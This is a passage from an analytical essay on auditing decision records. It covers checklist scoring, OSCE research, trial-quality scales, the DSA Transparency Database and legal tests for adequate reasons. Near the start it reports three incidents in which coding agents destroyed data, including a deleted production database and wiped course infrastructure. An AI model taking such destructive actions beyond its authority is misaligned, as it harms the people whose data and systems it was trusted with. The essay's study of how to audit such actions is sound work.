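Many organisations also add up the ticks. A lender might give each of its eight fields one point and report the total as a percentage. If a reader gives record A no point for its reason and full marks for everything else, it scores seven out of eight, or 87.5%. A copy of record B with only the date missing gets the same score, even though the applicant can use this copy to challenge her refusal and can do almost nothing with record A.

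Solozobov's maturity model includes a score of this kind, which averages the points given to seven properties. A property gets one point if it is fully recoverable, a value between zero and one (0.5 by default) if it is partly recoverable, and zero if it is unrecoverable.

He applied the model to three public incidents in which coding agents did damage, and all three received the same marks. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database. In August 2025 a user of the code editor Cursor reported that its agent had issued a command to delete files. In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Code ran a command that wiped the infrastructure of the course platform DataTalks.Club, including two and a half years of student submissions.

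| Property | Recoverable from the public record? | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted, and on whose authority | Fully | 1 |
| The action taken | Fully | 1 |
| The inputs | Partly | 0.5 |
| The state of affairs afterwards | Partly | 0.5 |
| The policy that applied | No | 0 |
| The limits on what the agent could do | No | 0 |
| The agent's reasoning | Unreadable | 1 |

The total is (2×1 + 2×0.5 + 2×0 + 1×1)/7, or 57.1%. The last full point is for reasoning that nobody can read. With the same evidence, the score is 3/6, or 50%, if the reasoning is left out, and 3/7, or 43%, if it counts as zero.

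Solozobov awards the point because, he argues, an auditor should ask whether the agent stayed within its authority rather than try to reconstruct what went on inside a language model. In place of the reasoning, his method records an "authorisation envelope" made up of the inputs the agent had, the constraints in force and the actions open to it. That is a defensible substitute when it exists. For these three incidents, however, he reports that the public record lacks the authorising policy and the tool permissions, and he classes the envelope as unrecoverable, so he is awarding the point for a substitute that is largely missing. Because the reasoning is also unreadable in all 140 of his scenarios, every score he reports includes the same seventh of the total.

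The default of 0.5 is another free choice, and Solozobov says he has not calibrated it. With the other marks unchanged, the score for the incidents could be anywhere from 43% to 71%, depending on what value between zero and one the two partly recoverable properties are given.

An average also lets a strong property make up for a missing one. Solozobov wants an auditor to be able to ask, about each incident, under what authority the agent carried out the destructive action. The two properties most relevant to that question, the policy and the limits on the agent, both score zero, but a reader who sees only "57.1%" would not know this. Solozobov lists this problem among the threats to his findings and publishes the separate marks alongside the total.

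His five maturity levels avoid the problem. They range from evidence that staff assemble by hand after a complaint to evidence that an organisation tests continuously. A system gets a level for each property, and its overall level is the lowest among the properties the auditor asks about. A system at level 4 for identity and level 2 for the basis of its decisions is therefore at level 2 for an auditor who asks about both. A lender could apply the same rule to its records, so that correct dates and reference numbers could not make up for an empty reason.

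### Checklists and clinical skill

For decades, medical schools have compared checklists with other judgments of the same performance, using real candidates. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), each candidate carries out a task at each of a series of stations, such as interviewing an actor who plays a patient. An examiner either ticks off a list of required actions or gives a global rating, an overall judgment of how well the candidate did.

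*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) reported that examiners' scores on done-or-not-done checklists failed to reward greater expertise. One possible explanation is that an experienced doctor needs fewer questions to reach a diagnosis and loses a mark for each listed question she does not ask. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, a later comparison from Saudi Arabia, adds that a list of critical actions often fails to show why a candidate did badly, for example whether he lacked knowledge or reasoned poorly.

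The finding has not held up as a general rule. Wood and Pugh point out that it rested mainly on two psychiatry stations. They analysed 27 stations from three sittings of an examination for doctors in their first to fourth year of specialist training in internal medicine. Checklist scores and global ratings rose equally with training at 13 stations. Only one station had ratings that rose while checklist scores did not.

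A 2015 systematic review also found more in favour of checklists than the early work had suggested. It covered 45 studies that used both checklists and global ratings in simulated tasks. Across the 16 studies with the relevant figures, the two scores had a correlation of 0.76, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together. The review also noted that every task needs its own checklist. Global ratings were more consistent from one station to the next (0.80 against 0.69), and the review noted that they might better capture the subtler parts of expertise.

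The design of the checklist seems to matter a good deal. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* describes a test of 45 physicians performing heart scans, in which the checklist did separate levels of expertise and was the more reliable of the two instruments. The researchers suggest this may be because each item had five grades instead of a yes or no. To choose a grade, the examiner has to judge how well the candidate performed the step, so the score includes some of the judgment that a yes-or-no tick leaves out.

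Checklists can measure skill in medicine, but the ones that worked were used by examiners who watched the performance and knew what a good one looks like. Software that checks a decision record for blanks has neither advantage, and its closest medical equivalent would be a program that confirmed that the candidate had handed in a form for every station.

### Twenty-five scales for the same trials

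Researchers who combine the results of several clinical trials often want to give more weight to the good ones, and have devised many scales for scoring quality. Jüni and colleagues (1999) tested whether the choice of scale matters. They took 17 trials that compared a newer form of heparin, a drug against blood clots, with an older form in surgical patients. They used each of 25 scales to divide the trials into high and low quality, and calculated the effect of the newer form in each group.

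With six of the scales, the high-quality trials showed no significant advantage for the newer drug, while the low-quality trials did. Seven scales gave the opposite result. With the remaining 12, the two groups gave similar results. So a reviewer could have reached either conclusion about the high-quality trials by choosing a suitable scale. The total scores had no significant association with the size of the effect.

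A full checklist is weak evidence partly because of what people put on it. *Quality of studies included*, a discussion of scales for scoring studies, notes that many scales give points for items with no direct bearing on whether a result is valid, such as whether the researchers had calculated in advance how many patients they needed. Medical examinations have the same problem. According to *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations*, doctors who draw up a checklist often disagree about the items and their weights. A lender that gives equal points for recording the date of a decision and the reason for it has also chosen weights, probably without discussing them.

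Jüni and colleagues did find one item that mattered on its own. In trials where the people judging the outcome knew which drug each patient had received, the apparent benefit was 35% larger on average, with a wide margin of error (1% to 57%). They recommended that reviewers assess a trial's relevant features individually instead of relying on a total score.

Two later papers qualify this advice. In *Scoring the quality of clinical trials*, Assendelft, Koes and colleagues (2000) agreed that readers should be critical of such checklists. But they had changed their own list, and complained that Jüni's group had used a version from the early 1990s. Single items are not always informative either. *Correlation of quality measures with estimates of treatment effect in meta-analyses* (2002) examined individual quality measures across many clinical areas. According to *Quality of studies included*,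 its 276 trials showed no association between the treatment effect and either of two widely used measures, double blinding and concealment of which treatment the next patient would get. An auditor of decision records should therefore look at the reason separately from the other fields, and check whether her way of judging reasons picks out the bad ones.

### What better agreement would prove

The evidence is mixed on whether checklists get different assessors to agree, as their defenders claim. Defenders also argue that global judgments are subjective and that a list prompts people to report what they did. In the 2015 review, examiners agreed about equally well on checklists (0.81) and on global ratings (0.78). In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, a study of 144 trainee doctors, the checklist was the weakest of three instruments. When other examiners rescored recordings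 of 22 of the trainees, agreement on the checklist was only 0.30 for whether an action was correct and 0.39 for whether it was timely. Checklist scores also had no significant correlation with a written knowledge test, whereas global ratings had a modest one (0.27).

Whether something is "correct" or "timely" is a matter of judgment, even when a checklist has a box for it. A completeness check doesn't require that judgment because it tests only whether a field is blank. Perfect agreement between two programs running the check is evidence that it is consistent, but not that it measures the quality of the reasoning, since they will also agree that a poorly reasoned record is complete if every field is filled.

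The better argument for a checklist is that it improves reporting. Jüni and colleagues could compare trials with and without blinded assessment only where they could tell which trials had it. Similarly, an auditor can question a 40% limit only if it is in the record, and somebody is more likely to write it down if a field requires it. This supports the claim that a complete record gives an auditor more to examine, which is a good reason for a lender to keep its checklist.

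## How fields are filled without being answered

If a lender's software blocks every refusal letter until the record is complete, someone has to enter text in the reason field, and a true and specific reason usually takes the longest to write.

### From a required field to an empty entry

Record A, whose stated reason is that the applicant "does not meet our lending criteria", could be produced without anyone being careless. Suppose the compliance department asks a developer to add a reason field. The scoring program gives her a number and an outcome but no sentence about the applicant, so she asks a company lawyer for wording. The lawyer supplies a sentence that is safe to send to anybody, and the program copies it into every later refusal. He wrote it before any of these people applied, so it cannot contain anything about them.

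Staff who write each reason themselves can still produce an uninformative one by restating the outcome or the rule. "Refused because the application was unsuccessful" repeats the decision field, and "refused under policy 3.2" repeats the rule field. Both may be true, but neither shows the applicant how the rule applied to her case, as the figure of 46% of income does in record B.

Sometimes the person filling in a form does not know the answer, and the form will not accept a blank. Brandes found an example in the EU's public database of content restrictions. One platform explained in its entry that the team that made the decision had not known the date of the content, so the platform had copied the date of the decision to be able to upload the entry. Without that note, a reader would have had little reason to doubt the date. Another platform had filled the required field for the facts it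 relied on with "VIDE", French for "empty", which would pass a check for blank fields.

Staff can also change a record after the event. One respondent to a survey reported in *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) described people making "mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets, then changing it back after the audits. An auditor who saw only the altered version would have found nothing missing.

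A careful reader can often recognise a template or a restatement, especially when comparing several records, but a copied date or an altered figure can look exactly like a true one.

### Formal structure and actual work

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered an explanation for this kind of gap in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because funders, regulators and the public expect them, whether or not they help with the work. These structures often get in the way of daily tasks, so organisations let actual practice differ from the formal structure, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Staff do the job in whatever way works, managers point to the structure when outsiders ask, and people avoid close inspection and trust that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly.

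On this account, the lender has a reason field because a regulator expects one, though the scoring model works without it. Filling the field from a template meets that expectation with almost no effort and doesn't change how the lender makes loans.

Michael Power, a British scholar of accounting, applied a similar idea to auditors in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). Auditors often cannot inspect the work, so they examine the organisation's system for controlling it. The organisation responds by producing records that are easy to audit, and the audit reassures outsiders even if nobody has looked at the work. Power also saw an opposite danger, which he called colonisation, where the demands of the audit reshape the work.

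If record-keeping is mostly decoupled from the work, we would expect staff to work much as they did before it was introduced, and to make similar entries for different cases. If colonisation is the better description, we would expect their working habits to change.

### What practitioners report

Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners about record-keeping around algorithmic systems. They recruited 400 working professionals with software experience through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and screened them with a short questionnaire. Those who said they worked with or managed algorithmic systems could take the full survey, until 100 had completed it. The respondents came from 21 countries, and most had five years' experience or less.

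Of the 100 respondents, 58 agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them called the changes positive. Only 22 said that employees had changed their behaviour. Many of these accounts were also favourable. One respondent wrote that colleagues "became more serious about the need for documenting what is relevant". But 23 said that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. Some respondents said colleagues had become less active or "depressed and less focused", and one said that people with weak technical skills tended to avoid parts of the process.

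Brandes cites the survey as evidence that some practitioners described falsified records, which goes a little further than the text. Chappidi and colleagues list falsification among the things people "may" do, along with delaying entries and classifying events favourably. The closest example they quote from a respondent is the changes made before audits.

A survey like this can show that a practice occurs, and one credible account of staff altering data for an audit is enough reason for an auditor to ask for the edit history. The survey cannot show how often the practice occurs, because the respondents chose to join a paid panel, described their own experience, and reported on employers whom nobody contacted. Even with a random sample of 100, a result of 22% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. People may also be reluctant to report evasion they took part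 in, and those new to a job may never have seen how colleagues worked before the records were introduced.

The answers give mixed support to the idea of ritual. Among respondents, 74% named monitoring or improving the system's performance as a purpose of keeping records, and only 31% named legal and regulatory compliance. If organisations kept records mainly for show, outside demands should be the main motive. Records that engineers use to find faults also have to be reasonably accurate. Decoupling seems more likely where an organisation records something only because it must, and 16% of respondents said that theirs had to keep information it would prefer not to. The person who described the changes before audits was talking about employees deceiving their own managers, whereas Meyer and Rowan were mostly concerned with organisations that present a front to outsiders.

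### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act provides a better test, because it has produced the largest public collection of individual decision records. Article 17 applies to hosting services, such as social networks and online marketplaces. When a service removes a post, hides it or suspends an account, it must send the affected user a "clear and specific" statement of reasons. The statement has to include:

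- the restriction and, where relevant, its territory and duration
- the facts and circumstances that the service relied on
- any use of automated means to find the content or decide on it
- the law or contractual term that the service applied, and why the content falls under it
- the ways in which the user can contest the decision

Under Article 24(5), online platforms must also submit each statement, without personal data, to the DSA Transparency Database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023. The database listed about 4.7 billion statements in November 2026.

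The Commission's submission form can record most of this information. In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) compared an early version with Article 17 and found that it lacked only one required item, information on how to contest the decision. The user should still get that information in her own copy of the statement. The current version has 35 fields. A platform must always describe the facts in free text and choose one of 17 broad categories, such as "scams and/or fraud". If it relies on its own terms of service, it must also name the term and explain why the content breaks it. Many of the more detailed fields are optional.

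Brandes compared the form with his ten questions. The form has room for full answers to four of them: the material, the decider, the rule and its application, and the resulting status. It has room for partial answers to two more, on the original claim and on what the decision does not establish. No field covers why the matter was open to dispute, what the restriction depends on, whether somebody could repeat the decision, or how to challenge it.

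### Twenty-five statements from 25 platforms

Brandes then read real statements to see how platforms use the discretion they have. He put the 396 platforms listed in the database's filter in a random but reproducible order and took the first statement listed for 2 November 2026 from each in turn, skipping platforms with none that day. He tried 54 platforms to get 25 statements. When the database returned errors for three platforms, he looked for their most recent statement instead, so two of the 25 come from later in the month.

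Brandes wrote the grading rules before he opened any of the sampled statements. Text counted as generic if it would fit any other decision of that kind that the platform had made on the same ground. The rules did not settle how to treat a reason that was narrower than the stated ground but still brief. After reading 13 statements, and before recording any grades, he adopted a stricter reading under which only a statement of fact about the particular item counted in full. He reports the results under both readings. One language model assigned the grades and a second reviewed them, but no person other than Brandes checked them.

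| What the free text offered on why the item fell under the rule | Statements | Counts as an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about this item | 1 | Yes, on both readings |
| A reason narrower than the stated ground, such as "Photo Quality Issue" | 6 | Only on the original reading |
| The name of a narrower rule, without what in the item met it | 3 | No |
| A restatement of the ground or category, a description of the process, or no rule at all | 15 | No |

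So seven statements explained why the item fell under the rule, or only one did on the stricter reading. In that one, the platform had removed a browser extension for requesting two named permissions that the extension did not use. The developer could check this claim and fix the problem the same day.

The six disputed statements vary in quality. A seller who receives "Photo Quality Issue" has to guess whether the picture was too dark, too small or out of focus. Another platform restricted an item "because it contains pre-owned products", and a seller whose goods are new would know exactly what to dispute. The stricter reading seems too harsh on the second statement and the original reading too lenient on the first, so the best count is probably between one and seven. Under either reading, Brandes's protocol was wrong in predicting that most statements would answer this question in full.

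Platforms also filled in fields with contradictory information. One statement described a terminated account as suspended. It also cited a report of a violation but named the platform's own initiative as the source. Another statement listed five possible reasons for the restriction. Its keyword indicated one of them, that the content was not in German, but the language field was set to German.

Brandes took one statement from each platform, whether the platform submits a handful or millions, so seven out of 25 does not mean that 28% of all statements contain an explanation. Even as an estimate for platforms, the figure is rough, since a random sample with this result would have a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 48%. He also saw only the public entries, and the statements that platforms sent to their users may have been more detailed.

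### The same sentence millions of times

The large studies, by contrast, cover too many statements for researchers to read and judge individually. Kaushal and colleagues analysed 131 million statements that platforms submitted over ten days in November 2023. In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) analysed all 353 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted during the database's first 100 days. They left out the long free-text fields, which they had sampled and judged uninformative for their questions.

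| Platform | Field | What the platform entered | Share of its statements | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Shopping | Facts relied on | One paragraph listing the kinds of information it considers | 99.5% | Kaushal and colleagues |
| TikTok | Facts relied on | A sentence attributing the decision to its own investigations | 98.5% | Kaushal and colleagues |
| Facebook and Instagram | Facts relied on | One of two sentences, that the content or the account "was determined to violate terms of use" | All | Kaushal and colleagues |
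| Facebook | Contractual term | A reference to section 3.2 of its terms | All that relied on its terms | Kaushal and colleagues |
| YouTube | Optional keyword | "Other" | About 83%; the rest had no keyword | Trujillo and colleagues |

The length of an entry does not indicate how specific it is. The average entry for the facts was 433 characters long at Google Shopping and 51 at Instagram, but Google Shopping's paragraph would fit any product and Instagram's sentence would fit any post.

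A statement can still be useful when one of its fields contains only template text. Google Shopping gave specific reasons in the field for the contractual term, and in 37% of cases the reason was a promotional overlay on an image. A merchant can act on that, even though the entry under "facts" is worthless. TikTok used the same field to name rules, such as the one on harassment and bullying. Facebook used stock phrases in both fields, so its statements were less informative.

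Kaushal and colleagues found that platforms based 99.8% of their statements on their own terms instead of on a law. This widely quoted figure does not measure hollow entries, because the ground and the category are separate fields, and a platform that relies on its own terms can still choose "scams and/or fraud" or another specific category. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) nevertheless treats the figure as the share of statements that used a catch-all category.

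Platforms mostly ignored the optional fields that would have added detail. In the 100 days that Trujillo and colleagues studied, none of the eight platforms gave the language of the content, although several probably detect it automatically. Only Pinterest and X (formerly Twitter) added a second category, in fewer than 0.04% of their statements. Ranucci and colleagues report that Drolsbach and Pröllochs, in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023), found that TikTok reported nearly 350 times as many actions per user as X, but without a matching difference in the depth of its reasons.

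### Entries that contradict the platform's own reports

Some filled fields appear to be false. The Act also requires large platforms to publish periodic transparency reports, and Trujillo and colleagues compared these with the database. X had marked all of its 466,400 statements as involving no automation, but in its report it attributed 36.5% of its actions on content and 74.3% of its actions on accounts to automated means. The report covered about 2 million actions in 54 days, more than four times as many as X submitted to the database in 100 days.

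X also classified 99.8% of the affected content as synthetic media, such as images made by AI, and recorded every item as created on the day of the decision. Trujillo and colleagues call this pattern very implausible. One platform in Brandes's sample admitted copying the decision date into the date field. That would make the dates match, but so would other errors.

TikTok had a smaller discrepancy, describing 95% of its removals as automated in the database but 45% in its report, which excluded advertisements. For both platforms, the periods only partly overlap, and each platform wrote both its report and its statements. The comparison therefore shows that at least one of the two accounts is probably wrong, but not which one.

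False entries can be unintentional. Snapchat credited a few hundred notices to "trusted flaggers", a status that only national authorities can grant under the Act, before any of them had done so. Snapchat had an internal programme with the same name, and Trujillo and colleagues regard the entries as an honest mistake.

### Why the fields stay empty

The number of decisions is the most obvious explanation for uninformative entries, but it doesn't seem to be a sufficient one, because software can evidently pass on a specific reason when somebody has programmed it to do so. Platforms submitted about 12 million statements a day in November 2023, too many for any staff to write by hand. AliExpress automated most or all of its decisions and still often gave specific reasons, such as telling one seller that she had chosen the wrong brand name for a product. Kaushal and colleagues counted 173,292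 statements about illegal content in which AliExpress gave a detailed explanation, though it wrote most of them in Chinese, which few European readers could use.

The ban on personal data limits what a platform can publish, and the database leaves out the content itself. This may explain some vague entries, but a platform can report without identifying anyone that a picture is too dark or that an extension requests a permission it does not use.

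The early studies also covered the platforms' first months of reporting. YouTube said it used "other" because it had not finished matching its own rules to the database's keywords. Brandes's sample is three years more recent and still mostly generic, which suggests that unfinished matching was not the main cause, although the sample covers different platforms. According to Ranucci and colleagues' summary of *Big data, small answers*, Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025) report that nearly half of the platforms they analysed gave no meaningful information beyond the compulsory category. The Commission has since standardised the reporting rules. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) checked eight platforms against the Commission's instructions and found that all eight departed from them. The data had a more uniform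 structure than before, but platforms still interpreted the same fields differently.

Ranucci and colleagues blame part of the problem on the form. One of its 17 categories is a catch-all for other violations of a platform's terms, with official subcategories that include nudity and age-specific restrictions. Age restrictions also appear under the protection of minors, so a platform that removes a post for violating one can correctly choose either category, and there is no rule for which to prefer. The form also lacks a category for some ordinary decisions, such as closing a shop because the seller failed to verify her identity.

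To test whether the overlap matters in practice, Ranucci and colleagues had a language model sort passages from the terms of 31 services into the 17 categories. The model made 21.4% of its assignments to the catch-all, more than to any other category, even though it has no legal risk to avoid. The overlap is visible in the form itself, but this result is weak evidence that it matters in practice, because a human annotator agreed with only 12% of the catch-all assignments in a test sample.

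Decoupling describes the evidence fairly well. The platforms filled in the required fields, the structure became more uniform, and the entry for the facts stayed the same across millions of different cases. Decoupling is harder to confirm as an explanation, because Meyer and Rowan assumed that real work goes on behind the formal structure, and the database does not show what moderators or their software knew when they decided. Google Shopping and TikTok clearly had some specific reason, because it appears in another field. For Facebook's statements, the public record does not show whether the platform withheld a specific reason or had none.

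The database still has some value beyond ritual. In *Trading nuance for scale?*, Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) examined 439 million statements and criticised the inconsistent reporting, but concluded that the database could let more people take part in overseeing platforms. Outsiders could compare X's statements with its own report only because X had to submit them.

Trujillo and colleagues recommend making the field for detailed keywords compulsory, and Ranucci and colleagues also want more compulsory fields. Platforms could then no longer leave these fields blank, but they could enter "other" every time, as YouTube has done. The field for the facts has always been compulsory, and platforms fill it with templates. Ranucci and colleagues also propose separating the overlapping categories and recording what kind of rule the platform enforced. These changes seem more promising because they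 would give platforms that want to answer honestly a clear place to do so. Somebody would still have to read the entries and reject uninformative ones from platforms that don't want to answer honestly.

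## How courts and regulators tell a reason from a formula

Judges were rejecting uninformative reasons long before automated decisions existed. Most of their tests apply to public bodies and do not bind private lenders, but auditors can still use them, because judges developed them for texts that would all pass a completeness check. Lenders are also subject to separate rules on explaining a refusal, which are stricter in some respects.

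### An inadequate reason and a wrong decision

EU institutions have a general duty to give reasons for their decisions. In *Commission of the European Communities v Chambre syndicale nationale* (1998), usually called Sytraval, firms that transport cash had complained that a competitor was receiving unlawful state aid from France. The European Commission rejected the complaint, and a lower court annulled the rejection. The Court of Justice of the European Union agreed that the Commission had not explained itself properly, but criticised the lower court for confusing this with the question of whether the Commission was right.

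As Brandes summarises the rule, a statement of reasons must "disclose in a clear and unequivocal fashion the reasoning followed by the institution". If it does not, the decision has a procedural defect, whether or not it is lawful in substance. Of the lender's four refusals, record A ("does not meet our lending criteria") would fail this test even if the applicant could not afford the loan. Record D, with the wrong 40% limit, would pass the test but fail on substance. An auditor who finds a record like A should therefore report that the lender has not explained the refusal, not that the refusal was wrong.

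Under this test, the text is judged from the recipient's point of view. *IECC v Commission T-110/95*, another EU ruling from 1998, requires reasons that let the person concerned learn what justified the measure, so that she can defend her rights.

In Vavilov (2019), Canada's Supreme Court found that an official had acted unreasonably in cancelling the citizenship of a man born in Toronto to Russian spies. The court observed that reasons that repeat the words of a statute, summarise the arguments and state a conclusion rarely help anyone understand why the official decided as she did. Such reasons omit the step in which she finds certain facts and explains why they meet the rule. Australian legislation explicitly requires this step. Brandes notes that where an Act requires written reasons, the official must set out her findings on the important questions of fact and refer to the evidence for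 them.

A lender could write, "Policy 3.2 requires repayments to be affordable. The applicant submitted that she could afford this loan. Having considered her submission, we find that the requirement is not met." This is much longer than the sentence in record A but contains no more information about the applicant. An auditor can identify such a text by crossing out everything that comes from the policy or restates the outcome. Nothing in this example would remain, whereas record B would still have the €989, the €2,150 and the 46%.

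### Reasons added later and reasons nobody acted on

American courts judge a public agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time, even if better grounds were available. The rule comes from SEC v Chenery (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from profiting on shares they bought during its reorganisation, because it believed earlier court rulings required this. The Supreme Court found that they did not, and refused to consider whether the order could stand on some other ground. The commission then reconsidered the case and reached the same result based on its own experience as a regulator, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1947.

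The Supreme Court applied the rule again in DHS v Regents (2020), about the government's attempt to end a programme that protected people from deportation if they had been brought to the country as children. After opponents had sued, a new head of the department issued a memorandum with further reasons, which the court declined to consider. An agency may later elaborate on its original reason, as Brandes reports, but may not add another. The court wanted to keep agencies accountable and to spare their opponents from having to respond to changing reasons.

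Suppose the lender tells an applicant that her repayments are too high for her income, and she complains. If the lender then sends her the calculation of 46%, it elaborates on the reason it already gave. If it replies that she has also lived at her address for only three months, that is a new reason, and an auditor should ask whether anyone considered her time at the address before she complained.

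Unlike those two rulings, the Supreme Court's decision in Department of Commerce v New York (2019) dealt with a reason that was false from the start. The Secretary of Commerce had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, and the only reason he gave was that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights. The majority accepted that the evidence before him could have supported the decision. But internal documents showed that he had wanted the question from early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. Although the administrative record ran to thousands of pages, the court concluded that the stated reason was contrived and sent the matter back to the department.

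The ruling is exceptional. Judges normally presume that officials act in good faith, and question whether a stated reason is the real one only after a strong showing of bad faith. Justice Thomas objected in dissent that the court had never before overturned an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. EU law sets a similarly demanding test for misuse of powers. In *IECC v Commission*, the judges required "objective, relevant and consistent factors" indicating that the institution had pursued aims other than those it stated.

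An auditor has more freedom than a judge here, because she can investigate the decision behind any record without suspecting anyone, and she does not need to prove bad faith. In the lender's record C, the postcode decided the outcome, but the text gives affordability as the reason. This could happen without anyone intending to deceive, for instance if one program makes the decision and another picks a plausible sentence to explain it.

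| Case | Question for an auditor | Answer for the lender's records |
|---|---|---|
| Sytraval | Can the applicant see from this text how the lender reached its decision? | Not in A. She can in D, although the refusal was wrong |
| Vavilov | Does anything about this applicant remain without the wording of the policy and the outcome? | Nothing in A |
| Chenery and Regents | Did the lender rely on this ground when it refused her? | The text alone cannot settle this for any of the four |
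| Department of Commerce v New York | Does other evidence point to a different ground? | Yes for C, once the auditor learns about the postcode |

### What American lenders must tell a refused applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, Regulation B, apply these ideas to private lenders. A lender in the United States must give a refused applicant, at least on request, the specific principal reasons for the refusal. Regulation B expressly rules out the stock answers that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. A lender that gave the sentence in record A as its reason would therefore break the law.

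Under the official commentary in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must also accurately describe the factors that the lender "actually considered or scored". If an application passes the scoring stage and an employee then refuses it, the reasons must come from what the employee reviewed. A lender that had enough information to decide may not give "incomplete application" as its reason just because something was missing from the form.

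Many lenders use a sample form with 23 listed reasons and a box for "other". The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* states that a lender does not comply by "simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed", which the form makes tempting and a completeness check would not catch. For example, a lender that looks only at references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", even though the form offers "insufficient credit references".

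The difference can be small and still matter to the applicant. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) discusses a bank that refused a mortgage to a man who was not a permanent resident. His income was sufficient and steady, but the bank could not establish that it would continue. The bank asked whether to give "insufficient income" as the reason. The journal answered that this would be inaccurate and suggested "unable to determine continuation or stability of income". An applicant told that his income was insufficient might look for a better-paid job, which would not help him.

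The CFPB applied the same rules to algorithms in two circulars, which it has since withdrawn. Under Circular 2022-03, as the law firm Krieg DeVault put it, a lender cannot excuse itself because its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand". The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with the sample form. It warned that if a lender used a model and refused an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would be too vague, and the lender would probably have to name the type of shop or give similar detail.

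The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) reports that the withdrawal was not necessarily final. NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation* points out that the CFPB did not dispute the content of any document in the withdrawal notice.

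The withdrawal removed no legal duties, because the circulars never created any of their own. The ban on ticking the nearest reason comes from Regulation B's appendix, which the 2023 circular quoted. The bureau revised Regulation B in April 2026, but the core changes listed in the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* concern discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes, not the reasons for a refusal. Lenders did lose the official examples about professions and shopping, which were hedged with "likely".

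Regulation B requires a lender's stated reasons to be accurate but requires little detail. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough, and according to the commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help her. For record B, the lender could tick "excessive obligations in relation to income", which would be accurate but would not let her check the 46% or find out about the 40% limit. A lawful notice can therefore be less useful than the decision record should be.

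The commentary also gives lenders some choice in how they identify the principal factors. A lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose an applicant got 20 points for income and 35 for credit history. If people who just passed averaged 30 and 40, her largest shortfall is in income (10 points against 5). If all applicants averaged 32 and 55, it is in credit history (20 points against 12). The main reason for the refusal therefore depends on the method, so an auditor who doesn't know which method the lender uses cannot tell whether the notice is correct.

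Some states require more. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that under a Colorado law taking effect on 1 January 2027, banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and let them correct mistakes. This would help an applicant find a wrong income figure, but the data alone would not show her which item mattered.

### Explaining a credit score in Europe

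The leading European case on automated credit decisions began when a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, as *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes, so the refusal made no sense to her. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided it. A second Austrian court, which had to enforce that ruling, asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do.

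In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled, in case C-203/22, that a company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in an automated decision. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, stresses that this description is meant to let the person understand which of her personal data the system used. The passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* also requires the explanation to be concise and intelligible.

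A company cannot satisfy this duty by sending the customer a complex mathematical formula or a description of every step in the calculation. She might learn nothing from the formula, even if it is correct. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell her the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. The lender could tell her in one sentence that, with the same income and repayments of up to €860 a month (40% of €2,150), she would have been within the limit. An auditor can look for such a sentence and check whether it is true of the system that made the decision.

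The court held that a company cannot refuse an explanation simply by claiming, as companies often do, that it would reveal trade secrets. The company has to submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on output from certain high-risk systems, if those decisions significantly affect someone. The affected person can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the "main elements of the decision taken" (quoted in Brandes). An auditor therefore also has to ask what the system contributed and what the human reviewer did, which many records leave unclear. Lenders and courts have little experience with the article so far.

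### Visa refusals prepared with Chinook

Canadian judges have applied Vavilov to refusals that officials prepared with software. The immigration department built Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that shows visa officers applicants' details and offers standard wording for their notes. In Haghshenas v Canada (2023), a man refused a work permit argued that software had made the decision. The Federal Court found that an officer had made it, with some input assembled by AI, and upheld the refusal. The judge considered the use of AI irrelevant because the court had to decide whether the decision was reasonable on the record.

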